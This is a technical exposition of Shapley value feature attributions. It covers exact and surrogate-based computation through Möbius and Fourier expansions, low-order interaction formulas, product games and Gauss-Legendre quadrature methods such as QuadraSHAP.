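# Exact and Surrogate-Based Shapley Attribution: TreeSHAP, RKHS-SHAP, Polynomial Surrogates and the Choice of Surrogate Class

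## Shapley attributions and the cost of computing them

Shapley values divide the output of a machine-learning model among its input features. Suppose a credit model scores one applicant well below average. A Shapley attribution splits that shortfall into one number for each feature, such as income, age or existing debt, and the numbers add up exactly to the shortfall. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s to measure each player's contribution to a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing attribution methods shared one additive form, proved that only the Shapley value has that form together with three properties they considered desirable, and named the result SHAP.

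Shapley values are hard to compute because their definition involves every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Some models have a structure that reduces the long sum over subsets to a short one. For other models, one can fit a simpler model to a limited number of evaluations and compute its Shapley values instead. Both approaches rely on the same small amount of algebra.

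### The value function and the Shapley value

Number the features 1 to $d$ and write $[d]$ for the whole set. A coalition $S$ is a subset of $[d]$ whose members count as present, while all other features count as absent. A value function $v$, which game theorists call a game, assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company: $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ come to work. On such a day employee $i$ would add $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions without $i$:

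$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

There are $\binom{d-1}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$ that leave out feature $i$, so the Shapley weights for each size from 0 to $d-1$ sum to $1/d$.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, wrote the same quantity as an expectation. If the players enter a room one at a time, in an order chosen uniformly at random, then $\phi_i$ is the expected increase in $v$ when $i$ enters. The probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there is $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$, which is the weight in the formula above.

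No other rule for dividing up a game satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ sum to $v([d])-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same value.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero receives zero.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$ for any games $v$ and $w$ on the same features and any numbers $a$ and $b$.

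(Shapley's original article, *A value for n-person games* (2009) in its online reprint, needs only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers players who contribute nothing.)

Linearity matters most for computation. If a complicated game is a sum of simple ones, its Shapley values are the sums of the simple games' Shapley values. The output of a tree ensemble is a sum over trees, and a polynomial is a sum of terms. Nearly every fast algorithm in this area splits a game into such pieces and then finds a short formula for the Shapley values of one piece.

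### From a model to a game

A model $f$ takes a full input vector, so it has no output for income and age alone. Computing a Shapley value therefore requires deciding how to handle the absent features. Let $x$ be the input whose prediction we want to explain, $x_S$ its values on the coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$.

The baseline value function takes the values of the absent features from one fixed reference input $x'$, so $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. The reference might be all zeros or the average of the data.

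The interventional value function averages over a distribution of references: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $X_{\bar S}$ follows its marginal distribution regardless of $x_S$. In practice, the average is over $n$ background points from the data. The interventional game is then the average of $n$ baseline games, so by linearity its Shapley values are the averages of the baseline Shapley values.

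The observational value function conditions on the features in $S$: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. If income and age are correlated and only income is in $S$, the applicant's income changes the distribution of ages used in the expectation.

For tree ensembles there is also a path-dependent version, which fills in absent features from the training proportions stored in the tree.

The names vary between papers, and Chen and colleagues write "marginal" for interventional and "conditional" for observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational game, then approximated it by the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two games generally agree only under that assumption. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a small example of the difference in *Feature relevance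 quantification in explainable AI*. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal and are each 1 half the time. At $x=(1,1)$ the interventional Shapley values are 1/2 and 0, while the observational ones are 1/4 and 1/4, which gives half the credit to a feature the model does not use.

The dummy axiom still holds in this example because it applies to $v$, and the second feature changes the observational $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude from such cases that the uniqueness theorem does not determine which attribution is right, because each value function has its own unique Shapley values. An "exact" algorithm is therefore exact only for a specified value function, and usually only for a specified set of background points.

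### The Möbius expansion

The definition of the Shapley value hides how simple it becomes for simple games. A change of basis brings this out. For each set of features $T$, let $u_T(S)$ equal 1 if all of $T$ is present in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Every value function is a weighted sum of these indicators,

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]}\alpha_T\,u_T(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}\alpha_T,\qquad \alpha_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,v(A),$$

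and the weights $\alpha_T$, the Möbius coefficients, are unique. Economists know them as Harsanyi dividends. One can also build them up from small sets to large: $\alpha_T$ is $v(T)$ minus the coefficients of all the proper subsets of $T$. It measures what the members of $T$ produce together beyond anything that smaller groups of them produce. The size $|T|$ is the interaction order of the term, and a game has degree $k$ if its largest term with a non-zero coefficient involves $k$ features.

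In this basis the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the features in its term. This follows from the axioms. By linearity, it is enough to prove it for a single indicator $u_T$. Features outside $T$ never change $u_T$, so they receive zero. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, and by efficiency those shares sum to $u_T([d])-u_T(\emptyset)=1$ when $T$ is not empty. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $1/|T|$. Averaging over random orders gives the same result, because $u_T$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $T$ is added, and each member is equally likely to be last. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives an algebraic proof that starts from the right-hand side, substitutes the formula for the coefficients and recovers the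 original weights.

The equal split is particular to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, and *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) writes it in the same basis with $2^{1-|T|}$ in place of $1/|T|$. Each member of a three-feature term then gets a quarter of the coefficient instead of a third, so the shares no longer add up to the coefficient. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the Harsanyi set, a family of attributions that can split each coefficient unequally, using any non-negative weights that sum to one within the term.

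Here is a game with three features to make this concrete:

$$v(S)=4\cdot\mathbb{1}[1\in S]+2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\{1,2\}\subseteq S]+3\cdot\mathbb{1}[\{1,2,3\}\subseteq S].$$

Feature 1 is worth 4 alone, features 1 and 2 together add another 2, and all three together add another 3. Each amount is split equally among the features that produce it, so the Shapley values are $4+2/2+3/3=6$ for feature 1, $2/2+3/3=2$ for feature 2, and $3/3=1$ for feature 3.

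The original definition needs all eight values of the game:

| $S$ | $\emptyset$ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

With $d=3$, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each single feature 1/6 and each pair 1/3. Feature 1 adds 4 to the empty coalition, 6 to {2}, 4 to {3} and 9 to {2,3}, so its value is $4/3+1+2/3+3=6$. Feature 2 adds 2 to {1}, 5 to {1,3} and nothing to the other two coalitions, so its value is $1/3+5/3=2$. Feature 3 adds 3 to {1,2} and nothing to the other three, so its value is 1. The values (6, 2, 1) sum to $v(\{1,2,3\})=9$, as efficiency requires.

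The direct calculation used twelve marginal contributions, and the Möbius calculation used three coefficients. The difference is unimportant in a game this small. With 30 features and the same three coefficients, the Möbius calculation would be no longer, while the direct one would run over more than a billion coalitions. But the Möbius calculation requires knowing the coefficients, and computing all of them from the values of an unfamiliar game takes all $2^d$ evaluations, as many as the direct calculation needs.

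### The Fourier expansion

A second basis describes the same games with parity functions. For each $T$ let $\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, which is $+1$ when an even number of the features in $T$ are present and $-1$ when an odd number are. Every value function has a unique expansion

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]}\beta_T\,\chi_T(S),\qquad \beta_T=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]}v(S)\,\chi_T(S),$$

and the $\beta_T$ are its Fourier coefficients.

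The proof for the Möbius basis works here with one change. For a single parity function, features outside $T$ are dummies and features inside $T$ are interchangeable. The total to share is $\chi_T([d])-\chi_T(\emptyset)=(-1)^{|T|}-1$. That is $-2$ if $|T|$ is odd and 0 if $|T|$ is even, so

$$\phi_i(v)=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

Parity terms of even order contribute nothing to any Shapley value. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) base an estimation algorithm on this fact in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

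Each basis can be converted into the other by expanding products. The indicator that feature $i$ is present equals $(1-\chi_{\{i\}})/2$, so $u_T$, the product of these indicators over $i\in T$, expands into parities $\chi_R$ with $R\subseteq T$. Conversely, $\chi_T$ is the product of the factors $1-2u_{\{i\}}$ over $i\in T$, which expands into indicators $u_R$ with $R\subseteq T$. Neither conversion raises the degree, so the functions of degree at most $k$ are the same set in both bases, and "a surrogate of degree 2" means the same thing whichever basis a paper uses.

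A game with few Möbius terms can have many Fourier terms, because one Möbius term on $T$ becomes $2^{|T|}$ Fourier terms. The three-feature game has only three non-zero Möbius coefficients, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero: $\beta_\emptyset=23/8$, $\beta_1=-23/8$, $\beta_2=-7/8$, $\beta_3=-3/8$, $\beta_{12}=7/8$, $\beta_{13}=\beta_{23}=3/8$ and $\beta_{123}=-3/8$. The odd-order coefficients still give the correct Shapley values. For feature 1, the formula gives $-2\,(-23/8-1/8)=6$.

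The Fourier basis is preferable to the Möbius basis when the coefficients must be estimated from noisy data. The parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different ones averages to zero over all coalitions, whereas the Möbius indicators overlap heavily. Suppose every evaluation of $v$ carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The formula for $\alpha_T$ adds and subtracts $2^{|T|}$ evaluations, so its noise has variance $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$, which is $32\sigma^2$ for a term with five features. The formula for $\beta_T$ averages all $2^d$ evaluations, so its noise has variance $\sigma^2/2^d$. Making all $2^d$ evaluations is infeasible for a large game, but the difference in noise still matters in practice. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier algorithm based on sparse Möbius coefficients failed because the basis amplified noise, so they switched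 to Fourier coefficients in *SPEX*, which explains the outputs of language models with up to about a thousand input features.

### How fast the sum grows

A general game has $2^d$ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the value of every one. The last column below assumes one millisecond per coalition, the fastest setting in the running-time experiments of Fumagalli and colleagues.

| Features $d$ | Coalitions $2^d$ | Time at 1 ms each |
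|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 12 days |
| 100 | about $1.27\times10^{30}$ | about $4\times10^{19}$ years |

These counts are for a single prediction, and they can understate the number of model calls because each value of the interventional game is an average over background points. With 50 background points, the number Fumagalli and colleagues used for their tabular data, 10 features require 51,200 model calls. The observational game is harder to compute because it first requires estimating a conditional distribution for each coalition.

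Brute-force computation of Shapley values is practical with 10 features, possible with about 20 if the model is fast to evaluate, and infeasible with 100. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time.

Structure in a game can make its Shapley values easier to compute, as one of Shapley's own examples from 1967 shows. A landlord owns a cornfield that $d-1$ peasants can work. With the landlord and $\ell$ peasants, the crop is worth $p(\ell)$, and without the landlord there is no crop. In a random order, the landlord is equally likely to arrive after any number of peasants from 0 to $d-1$, so the landlord's Shapley value is the average of $p(0),p(1),\dots,p(d-1)$. The peasants share the rest of the full crop $p(d-1)$ equally. With 100 players, this game has $2^{100}$ coalitions, but 100 numbers determine all its Shapley values because $v$ depends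 only on whether a coalition includes the landlord and how many peasants it has.

Machine-learning models rarely have that much symmetry. Many of them do have other kinds of structure that shorten the sum.

### Exact methods and fitted surrogates

A class of games with cheap Shapley values is useful in two quite different situations.

In the first case, the model being explained already belongs to the class. The simplest example is a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$. Its interventional game has degree 1, so making feature $i$ present changes $v$ by $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$ whatever other features are present, and this change is the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee list this result as Linear SHAP. Researchers have also found exact algorithms for much richer models, including tree ensembles, Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. These algorithms use the model's parameters,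 such as weights, splits or kernel values, to compute the Shapley values of the chosen game without sampling error. However, each algorithm works only for its own type of model and value function.

In the second situation, the model is a black box or has no useful structure, so one can only choose a coalition $S$ and observe $v(S)$. Surrogate methods evaluate $v$ on $m$ coalitions, where $m$ is the evaluation budget, and fit a simpler function $\hat v$ from a tractable class to the results. This function is called a surrogate, or in some papers a proxy, and its exact Shapley values serve as estimates of those of $v$. KernelSHAP, the best-known general-purpose estimator, uses a linear surrogate. Later methods fit polynomials, sparse Fourier expansions or boosted trees.

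A surrogate in this sense approximates the game for one prediction. Its inputs are $d$ bits that record which features are present, not the original feature values. A small tree ensemble can therefore stand in for a large language model, because it only has to predict how the output for one passage changes as words are removed. Once the trees are fitted, an exact algorithm for tree ensembles computes the ensemble's Shapley values, so exact methods are often the last step of a surrogate method.

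Exact Shapley values are also useful for checking surrogates, because measuring an estimator's error requires the true answer. Fumagalli and colleagues computed them by exhaustive summation for a language game with 14 features and an image game with 16, which have 16,384 and 65,536 coalitions. For tabular data with up to 101 features, they explained tree ensembles, for which an exact algorithm can compute the values even when there are too many coalitions to enumerate.

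The two situations differ in where error can come from. An exact method leaves only the choice of value function and background data to argue about. With a surrogate, linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(\hat v)=\phi_i(v-\hat v),$$

so the error in each attribution is the Shapley value of whatever the surrogate missed. A surrogate can miss a good deal and still do well, provided the missing part has small Shapley values. It could get every even-order Fourier coefficient wrong at no cost.

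A richer surrogate class can leave a smaller residual, but it also has more coefficients to learn from the same $m$ evaluations. With 100 features, a polynomial of degree 1 has 101 coefficients, one of degree 2 has 5,051 and one of degree 3 has 166,751. For the 101-feature problem in their main comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues allowed 11,126 evaluations. That is about twice as many as a full quadratic requires, but far too few to determine a full cubic unless most of its coefficients are zero and the algorithm can find the nonzero ones.

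## Why low-order and product structure make exact computation cheap

The Möbius formula has one term for each non-zero coefficient, so it is short when a game has few of them. Models whose features interact only in small groups produce such games. When a model instead multiplies one factor per feature, all $2^d$ coefficients of its game can be non-zero. Its Shapley values still take little computation, because the sum over coalitions reduces to an integral over a single variable.

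### Linear and additive models

For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, the formula $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$ can be read off the interventional game, in which absent features contribute their means:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

The right-hand side is already the Möbius expansion. Each term involves at most one feature, so no term has to be divided among features, and the calculation needs only $d$ means. Correlations between features make no difference, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. An additive model, which replaces each $w_jx_j$ with an arbitrary function $f_j(x_j)$, works the same way and gives $\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$.

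With the observational value function, the game can have a higher degree than the model. In the example of Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, $f(x)=x_1$ and the two features are always equal. The observational game has value 1/2 on the empty coalition and 1 on the other three. The pair therefore has Möbius coefficient $1-1-1+1/2=-1/2$, so the game has degree 2 even though the model is linear.

Additive structure has other limits too. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that, when features are independent, the Shapley values of an additive regression model can be computed in polynomial time as long as the mean of each component is easy to compute. If the components are neural networks with continuous inputs, the means are hard to compute and the problem becomes #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Taking the means over $n$ background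 points removes this difficulty for regression, but not for classification, where a threshold turns the additive score into a yes-or-no answer. The thresholded output is no longer additive, and the paper shows that computing its Shapley values is #P-complete for every type of component it studies.

### Models with small interactions

Suppose the model is a sum of components that each use only a few features, such as $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, show that for baseline and interventional games one can compute the Shapley values of each component separately and add them up. All features outside a component are dummies in its game, so a component with $k$ features has only $2^k$ coalitions to consider. For the pair above and a reference input $x'$, feature 1 receives

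$$\tfrac12\bigl[f_{12}(x_1,x_2')-f_{12}(x_1',x_2')\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f_{12}(x_1,x_2)-f_{12}(x_1',x_2)\bigr].$$

The result is simpler still if the features are independent and each component averages to zero over any one of its features, as in the functional ANOVA decomposition. Making any of a component's features absent then sets the component to zero, so its value at $x$ is a Möbius coefficient, which the Shapley value splits equally among the component's features. For $f(x)=\sum_jx_j+x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal features, $\phi_1=x_1+x_1x_2/2$. Conversely, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that if $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$, the Möbius coefficients of $v$ at each input $x$ are the components of a decomposition of $f$.

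Often the decomposition is unknown but its order has a known limit. For example, a boosted tree ensemble of depth 4 has no interaction among more than four features, because a path from root to leaf tests at most four. Such a limit is enough to give an exact formula for the Shapley values that uses only values of $v$.

When the value function has degree 2, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ for single features and $\alpha_{ij}$ for pairs, adding $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes its value by $\alpha_i+\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{ij}$. Adding $i$ to the coalition of all the other features outside $S$ changes its value by $\alpha_i$ plus the remaining pair coefficients that involve $i$. For any $S$, the average of the two changes is $\alpha_i+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}$, which is the Shapley value of $i$. If $S$ is empty for every feature, the calculation uses only the $2d+2$ coalitions of sizes 0, 1,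 $d-1$ and $d$. A full quadratic in 100 features has 5,051 coefficients, but the Shapley values depend only on sums of them, so 202 evaluations are enough.

For higher orders, let $D_s$ be the average marginal contribution of $i$ to coalitions of size $s$. The Shapley value is the plain average of $D_0,\dots,D_{d-1}$. A random coalition of size $s$ contains the other $|T|-1$ members of a term $T$ with probability $\binom{s}{|T|-1}/\binom{d-1}{|T|-1}$, so in a game of degree $k$, $D_s$ is a polynomial in $s$ of degree at most $k-1$. A few of its values determine its average. Hu and Wang use the smallest and largest sizes, which have the fewest coalitions. For orders 3 and 4, their equations give

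$$\phi_i=\frac{7-d}{12}\,(D_0+D_{d-1})+\frac{d-1}{12}\,(D_1+D_{d-2}).$$

With 100 features, this takes 10,102 evaluations in total to compute all the attributions, while a full polynomial of degree 4 has 4,087,976 coefficients. Orders 5 and 6 also need $D_2$ and $D_{d-3}$, and each further increase of two in the order multiplies the work by roughly $d$.

The formula gives wrong attributions if the game has terms with more features than assumed. The order-4 version gives each member of a five-feature term 1/6 of the coefficient instead of 1/5, a small error, but it gives each member of a ten-feature term $-1/4$ instead of $1/10$. Its weights also grow in magnitude with $d$, reaching $-7.75$ and $8.25$ at 100 features, which magnifies noise in the evaluations. When the order is unknown, Hu and Wang suggest trying orders 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on until the attributions stop changing, but this heuristic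 has no guarantee.

### Product games

Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.1 claims a year for a reference driver. For a particular customer, it multiplies that rate by 2 for age, by 3 for the type of car and by 0.5 for the place of residence, which gives 0.3 claims. Apart from the constant 0.1, the value of a coalition is the product of its members' factors:

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}u_j,\qquad v(\emptyset)=1.$$

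Pierre Dehez studied these product games in a 2024 article. Low-order formulas don't help with them. Writing each factor as $1+(u_j-1)$ and expanding the product gives the Möbius coefficients $\alpha_T=\prod_{j\in T}(u_j-1)$, which are all nonzero unless some factor equals 1.

Adding feature $i$ multiplies the value of a coalition by $u_i$, so its marginal contribution is $(u_i-1)\prod_{j\in S}u_j$ and

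$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\mu(|S|)\prod_{j\in S}u_j,\qquad \mu(s)=\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}.$$

The way out is to write the Shapley weight as an integral:

$$\mu(s)=\int_0^1t^s(1-t)^{d-s-1}\,dt.$$

To see why, suppose each feature arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so all orders of arrival are equally likely. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature arrives before it with probability $t$. The probability that exactly the $s$ members of $S$ arrive before $i$ is $t^s(1-t)^{d-s-1}$, and averaging this over $t$ gives the Shapley weight.

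Putting the integral into the sum gives each member of $S$ a factor $tu_j$ and each other feature a factor $1-t$. The sum runs over every way of choosing one or the other for each feature, so it is the expansion of a product:

$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

For any given $t$, the integrand now takes $d-1$ multiplications instead of a sum over $2^{d-1}$ coalitions.

In 1972, Guillermo Owen found an integral of this kind for every game, as Wei and Wei (2025) recount in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors*. Written with Möbius coefficients, his integrand is $\sum_{T\ni i}\alpha_Tt^{|T|-1}$, and integrating each power of $t$ gives the usual factor $1/|T|$. For a general game, this integrand has as many terms as the original sum, but for a product game it is short because the expected value of a product of independent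 factors is the product of their expected values.

For the insurance customer, $u=(2,3,0.5)$ and the three integrals are

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1(1+2t)(1-\tfrac t2)\,dt=\tfrac{17}{12},\qquad \phi_2=2\int_0^1(1+t)(1-\tfrac t2)\,dt=\tfrac{13}{6},\qquad \phi_3=-\tfrac12\int_0^1(1+t)(1+2t)\,dt=-\tfrac{19}{12}.$$

The attributions sum to 2, which is $v([3])-v(\emptyset)=3-1$. Multiplying them by 0.1 converts them to claims a year, so age adds 0.142, the car adds 0.217 and the place of residence removes 0.158. On a logarithmic scale the same model is linear, with attributions $\log2$, $\log3$ and $-\log2$, so age and residence cancel exactly, although they do not quite cancel on the scale of claims. The algorithm cannot determine which scale to explain, because that depends on the question being asked.

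### Elementary symmetric polynomials

We can evaluate the integral by returning to the sum and grouping the coalitions by size. Let $e_s$ be the sum of the products $\prod_{j\in S}u_j$ over all coalitions $S$ of size $s$ without $i$. Then $\phi_i=(u_i-1)\sum_s\mu(s)\,e_s$. The $e_s$ are the elementary symmetric polynomials of the other factors, which are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_{j\ne i}(1+u_jz)$. Multiplying in one factor at a time gives all of them in $O(d^2)$ steps. For the customer's age, the other factors are 3 and 0.5, and $(1+3z)(1+0.5z)=1+3.5z+1.5z^2$. With Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the sum is again 17/12.

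Starting afresh for each feature would take on the order of $d^3$ steps. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, reduce this to $d^2$ for all features together with an algorithm called PKeX-Shapley. It puts the features in a fixed order and treats those before $i$ and those after $i$ separately. A forward pass computes the polynomial coefficients for the factors before each feature. A backward pass does the same for the factors after it and combines them with the Shapley weights on the way:

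$$G_{d+1,s}=\mu(s),\qquad G_{j,s}=G_{j+1,s}+u_j\,G_{j+1,s+1}.$$

If $c_s$ is the coefficient of $z^s$ from the factors before $i$, then $\phi_i=(u_i-1)\sum_sc_s\,G_{i+1,s}$, a single sum of at most $d$ terms.

Both passes only add and multiply, which is good for numerical accuracy. The coefficients can also be found by evaluating the polynomial at $d$ points and solving a linear system, but this amplifies rounding errors exponentially as the degree grows. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet report that this method is already unstable at around 50 features.

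### Gauss-Legendre quadrature

The other way is to evaluate the integrand at a few points, called nodes, and take a weighted sum. With the $q$ node positions and $q$ weights of Gauss-Legendre quadrature, this sum equals the integral for every polynomial of degree up to $2q-1$. The integrand here has degree at most $d-1$, so $\lceil d/2\rceil$ nodes are enough.

Three features need two nodes, at $\frac12\pm\frac1{2\sqrt3}$, each with weight 1/2. For the customer's age, the integrand is about 1.2723 at the lower node and 1.5610 at the upper one, and the two values average 17/12. The nodes are irrational, so a computer has to round them. Wei and Wei point out that this makes "exact" quadrature exact only up to rounding, whereas the polynomial coefficients give an exact fraction if both the factors and the arithmetic are rational.

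The products for different features differ by one factor, so at each node we can multiply all $d$ factors once and then divide out $u_i$'s factor for each $i$. The work is therefore proportional to $dq$, or $d^2$ in the exact case. Wei and Wei count $3d^2-2d$ arithmetic operations for a version that avoids division, or 29,800 for 100 features. They calculate that sampling 100,000 random orders for a product game of that size takes about 40 million operations, and the estimates were still off by up to $7.9\times10^{-4}$.

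Their own method uses a relation between the attributions,

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=(u_i-u_j)\int_0^1\prod_{r\ne i,j}(1-t+tu_r)\,dt,$$

to compute one value exactly and estimate the others from it with error bounds, at about half the cost. The relation also shows that when all factors are positive, the feature with the larger factor always has the larger Shapley value. Ranking the features in a single product game thus requires no integration at all. A sum of several product games has no such shortcut.

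### Fewer nodes for a chosen tolerance

With thousands of features, even $d^2$ operations are slow. But if most factors are close to 1, the integrand is a gentle curve, and far fewer than $d/2$ nodes can integrate it accurately. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, derive a bound that tells the user in advance how many nodes are enough. Let $M_j=\max(1,|u_j|)$ and

$$\Lambda_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{|1-u_j|}{M_j},$$

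which measures how much the factors change in total between absent and present. With $q$ nodes, the error in $\phi_i$ is at most

$$|u_i-1|\Bigl(\prod_{j\ne i}M_j\Bigr)B(q,\Lambda_i),\qquad B(q,\Lambda)=\inf_{\rho>1}\;\frac{32}{15}\,\frac{\rho^{-2q}}{1-\rho^{-2}}\,\exp\!\Bigl(\frac{\Lambda}{4}(\rho+\rho^{-1}-2)\Bigr).$$

The bound comes from a standard quadrature theorem, which uses an ellipse around the interval $[0,1]$ in the complex plane, with its size set by $\rho$. The quadrature error is at most proportional to $\rho^{-2q}$ times the largest absolute value of the integrand on the ellipse. A larger ellipse gives faster decay but a larger maximum. The maximum is easier to bound here than for an arbitrary function because the integrand is a product of linear factors, each of which is easy to maximize on an ellipse. The exponential in $B$ bounds how much their product can grow beyond $\prod_{j\neq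 i}M_j$. Solving one equation in one unknown numerically then gives the best $\rho$.

QuadraSHAP computes these quantities from the factors and searches for the smallest number of nodes $q$ that brings the bound below the user's tolerance for every feature. If no $q$ below $\lceil d/2\rceil$ meets the tolerance, it uses $\lceil d/2\rceil$. For large $\Lambda$, $q$ is roughly $\frac12\sqrt{\Lambda\ln(1/\eta)}$, where $\eta$ is the tolerance divided by the scale factor in front of $B$. With $\Lambda=1{,}000$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, that is about 59. Wei and Wei noticed that an earlier version of the bound was missing a factor of $\rho^2$, so it could fall to zero when the real error did not. The September 2026 version has the correct constant.

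Mohammadi and colleagues tested the bound on four types of model with 1,000 features, for which the exact rule has 500 nodes. They explained 100 inputs per type at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$:

| Model and output | Nodes the bound required (median) | Nodes that would have sufficed for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, prediction | 4 | 3 |
| Poisson regression, mean | 24 | 10 |
| Naive Bayes, odds | 30 | 11 |
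| Logistic regression, odds | 43 | 14 |

The bound held every time, though it was loose by a factor of up to about five. These counts depended only partly on the number of features. In the main experiment, models with more features also had more total signal. With total signal held fixed, the median for logistic regression at 1,000 features fell from 43 to 23.

Long products also cause a numerical problem. The product of 50,000 factors of 1.02 and 50,000 factors of 0.98 is about $2\times10^{-9}$, but if the factors of 1.02 are multiplied first, the running product reaches about $10^{430}$, far beyond the largest double-precision number. QuadraSHAP therefore adds the logarithms of the factors' absolute values, tracks the signs separately, and subtracts feature $i$'s logarithm to leave that feature out. If a factor is zero at a node, its logarithm does not exist, so a variant instead combines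 the products of the factors before and after each feature.

The largest test was a Cox model, a standard model of survival times that multiplies a patient's risk by one factor per feature. It had 396,065 features, all measurements of DNA methylation, and was trained on 383 patients with a type of brain tumour. The researchers explained the model's predictions for five other patients, using 30 training patients as background. Exact quadrature needed 198,033 nodes and took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the bound required only 41 to 53 nodes, which cut the time to 0.36 seconds.

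Neither time includes constructing the nodes and weights, which is trivial for 50 nodes but may not be for 198,033. Wei and Wei note that widely used library routines solve a dense eigenvalue problem, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. For 198,033 nodes, the dense matrix would fill more than 300 gigabytes in double precision. Faster constructions exist, and the nodes can be reused for any other game.

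The guarantee covers only the quadrature rule's error in exact arithmetic. It excludes rounding error, which seems to have dominated in the Cox test, where the largest discrepancy from the exact run was $1.75\times10^{-7}$ at all three tolerances, $10^{-1}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$. It also excludes the error from using 30 background patients to represent a whole population, which could easily be much larger. The tolerance is also absolute. If 396,065 attributions add up to 1, their average is about $2.5\times10^{-6}$, so an error of $10^{-6}$ is negligible for the most important features but substantial for a typical one.

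### Models that are sums of products

Few models are a single product, but by linearity it is enough for a model to be a sum of products, $f(x)=\sum_rc_r\prod_jg_{rj}(x_j)$. Take one of these products and one background point $x'$. A present feature contributes the factor $a_j=g_{rj}(x_j)$ and an absent one $b_j=g_{rj}(x'_j)$. The same derivation as before gives

$$\phi_i=(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl((1-t)\,b_j+t\,a_j\bigr)\,dt,$$

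which needs no division and so allows factors of zero. Weighting by $c_r$, summing over the products and averaging over the background points gives the interventional Shapley values of the model. Mohammadi and colleagues list the models that this covers:

| Model | Output explained | Factor of feature $j$ | Number of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-link regression, such as Poisson | mean | $e^{w_jx_j}$ | 1 |
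| Cox model | risk relative to a baseline | $e^{w_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Logistic regression | odds | $e^{w_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | odds | ratio of the likelihoods of $x_j$ in the two classes | 1 |
| Product-kernel machine | prediction | similarity of $x_j$ to the same feature of a training point | one per training point |
| Tree ensemble | prediction | 1 if $x_j$ passes the tests on the path to a leaf, otherwise 0 | one per leaf |

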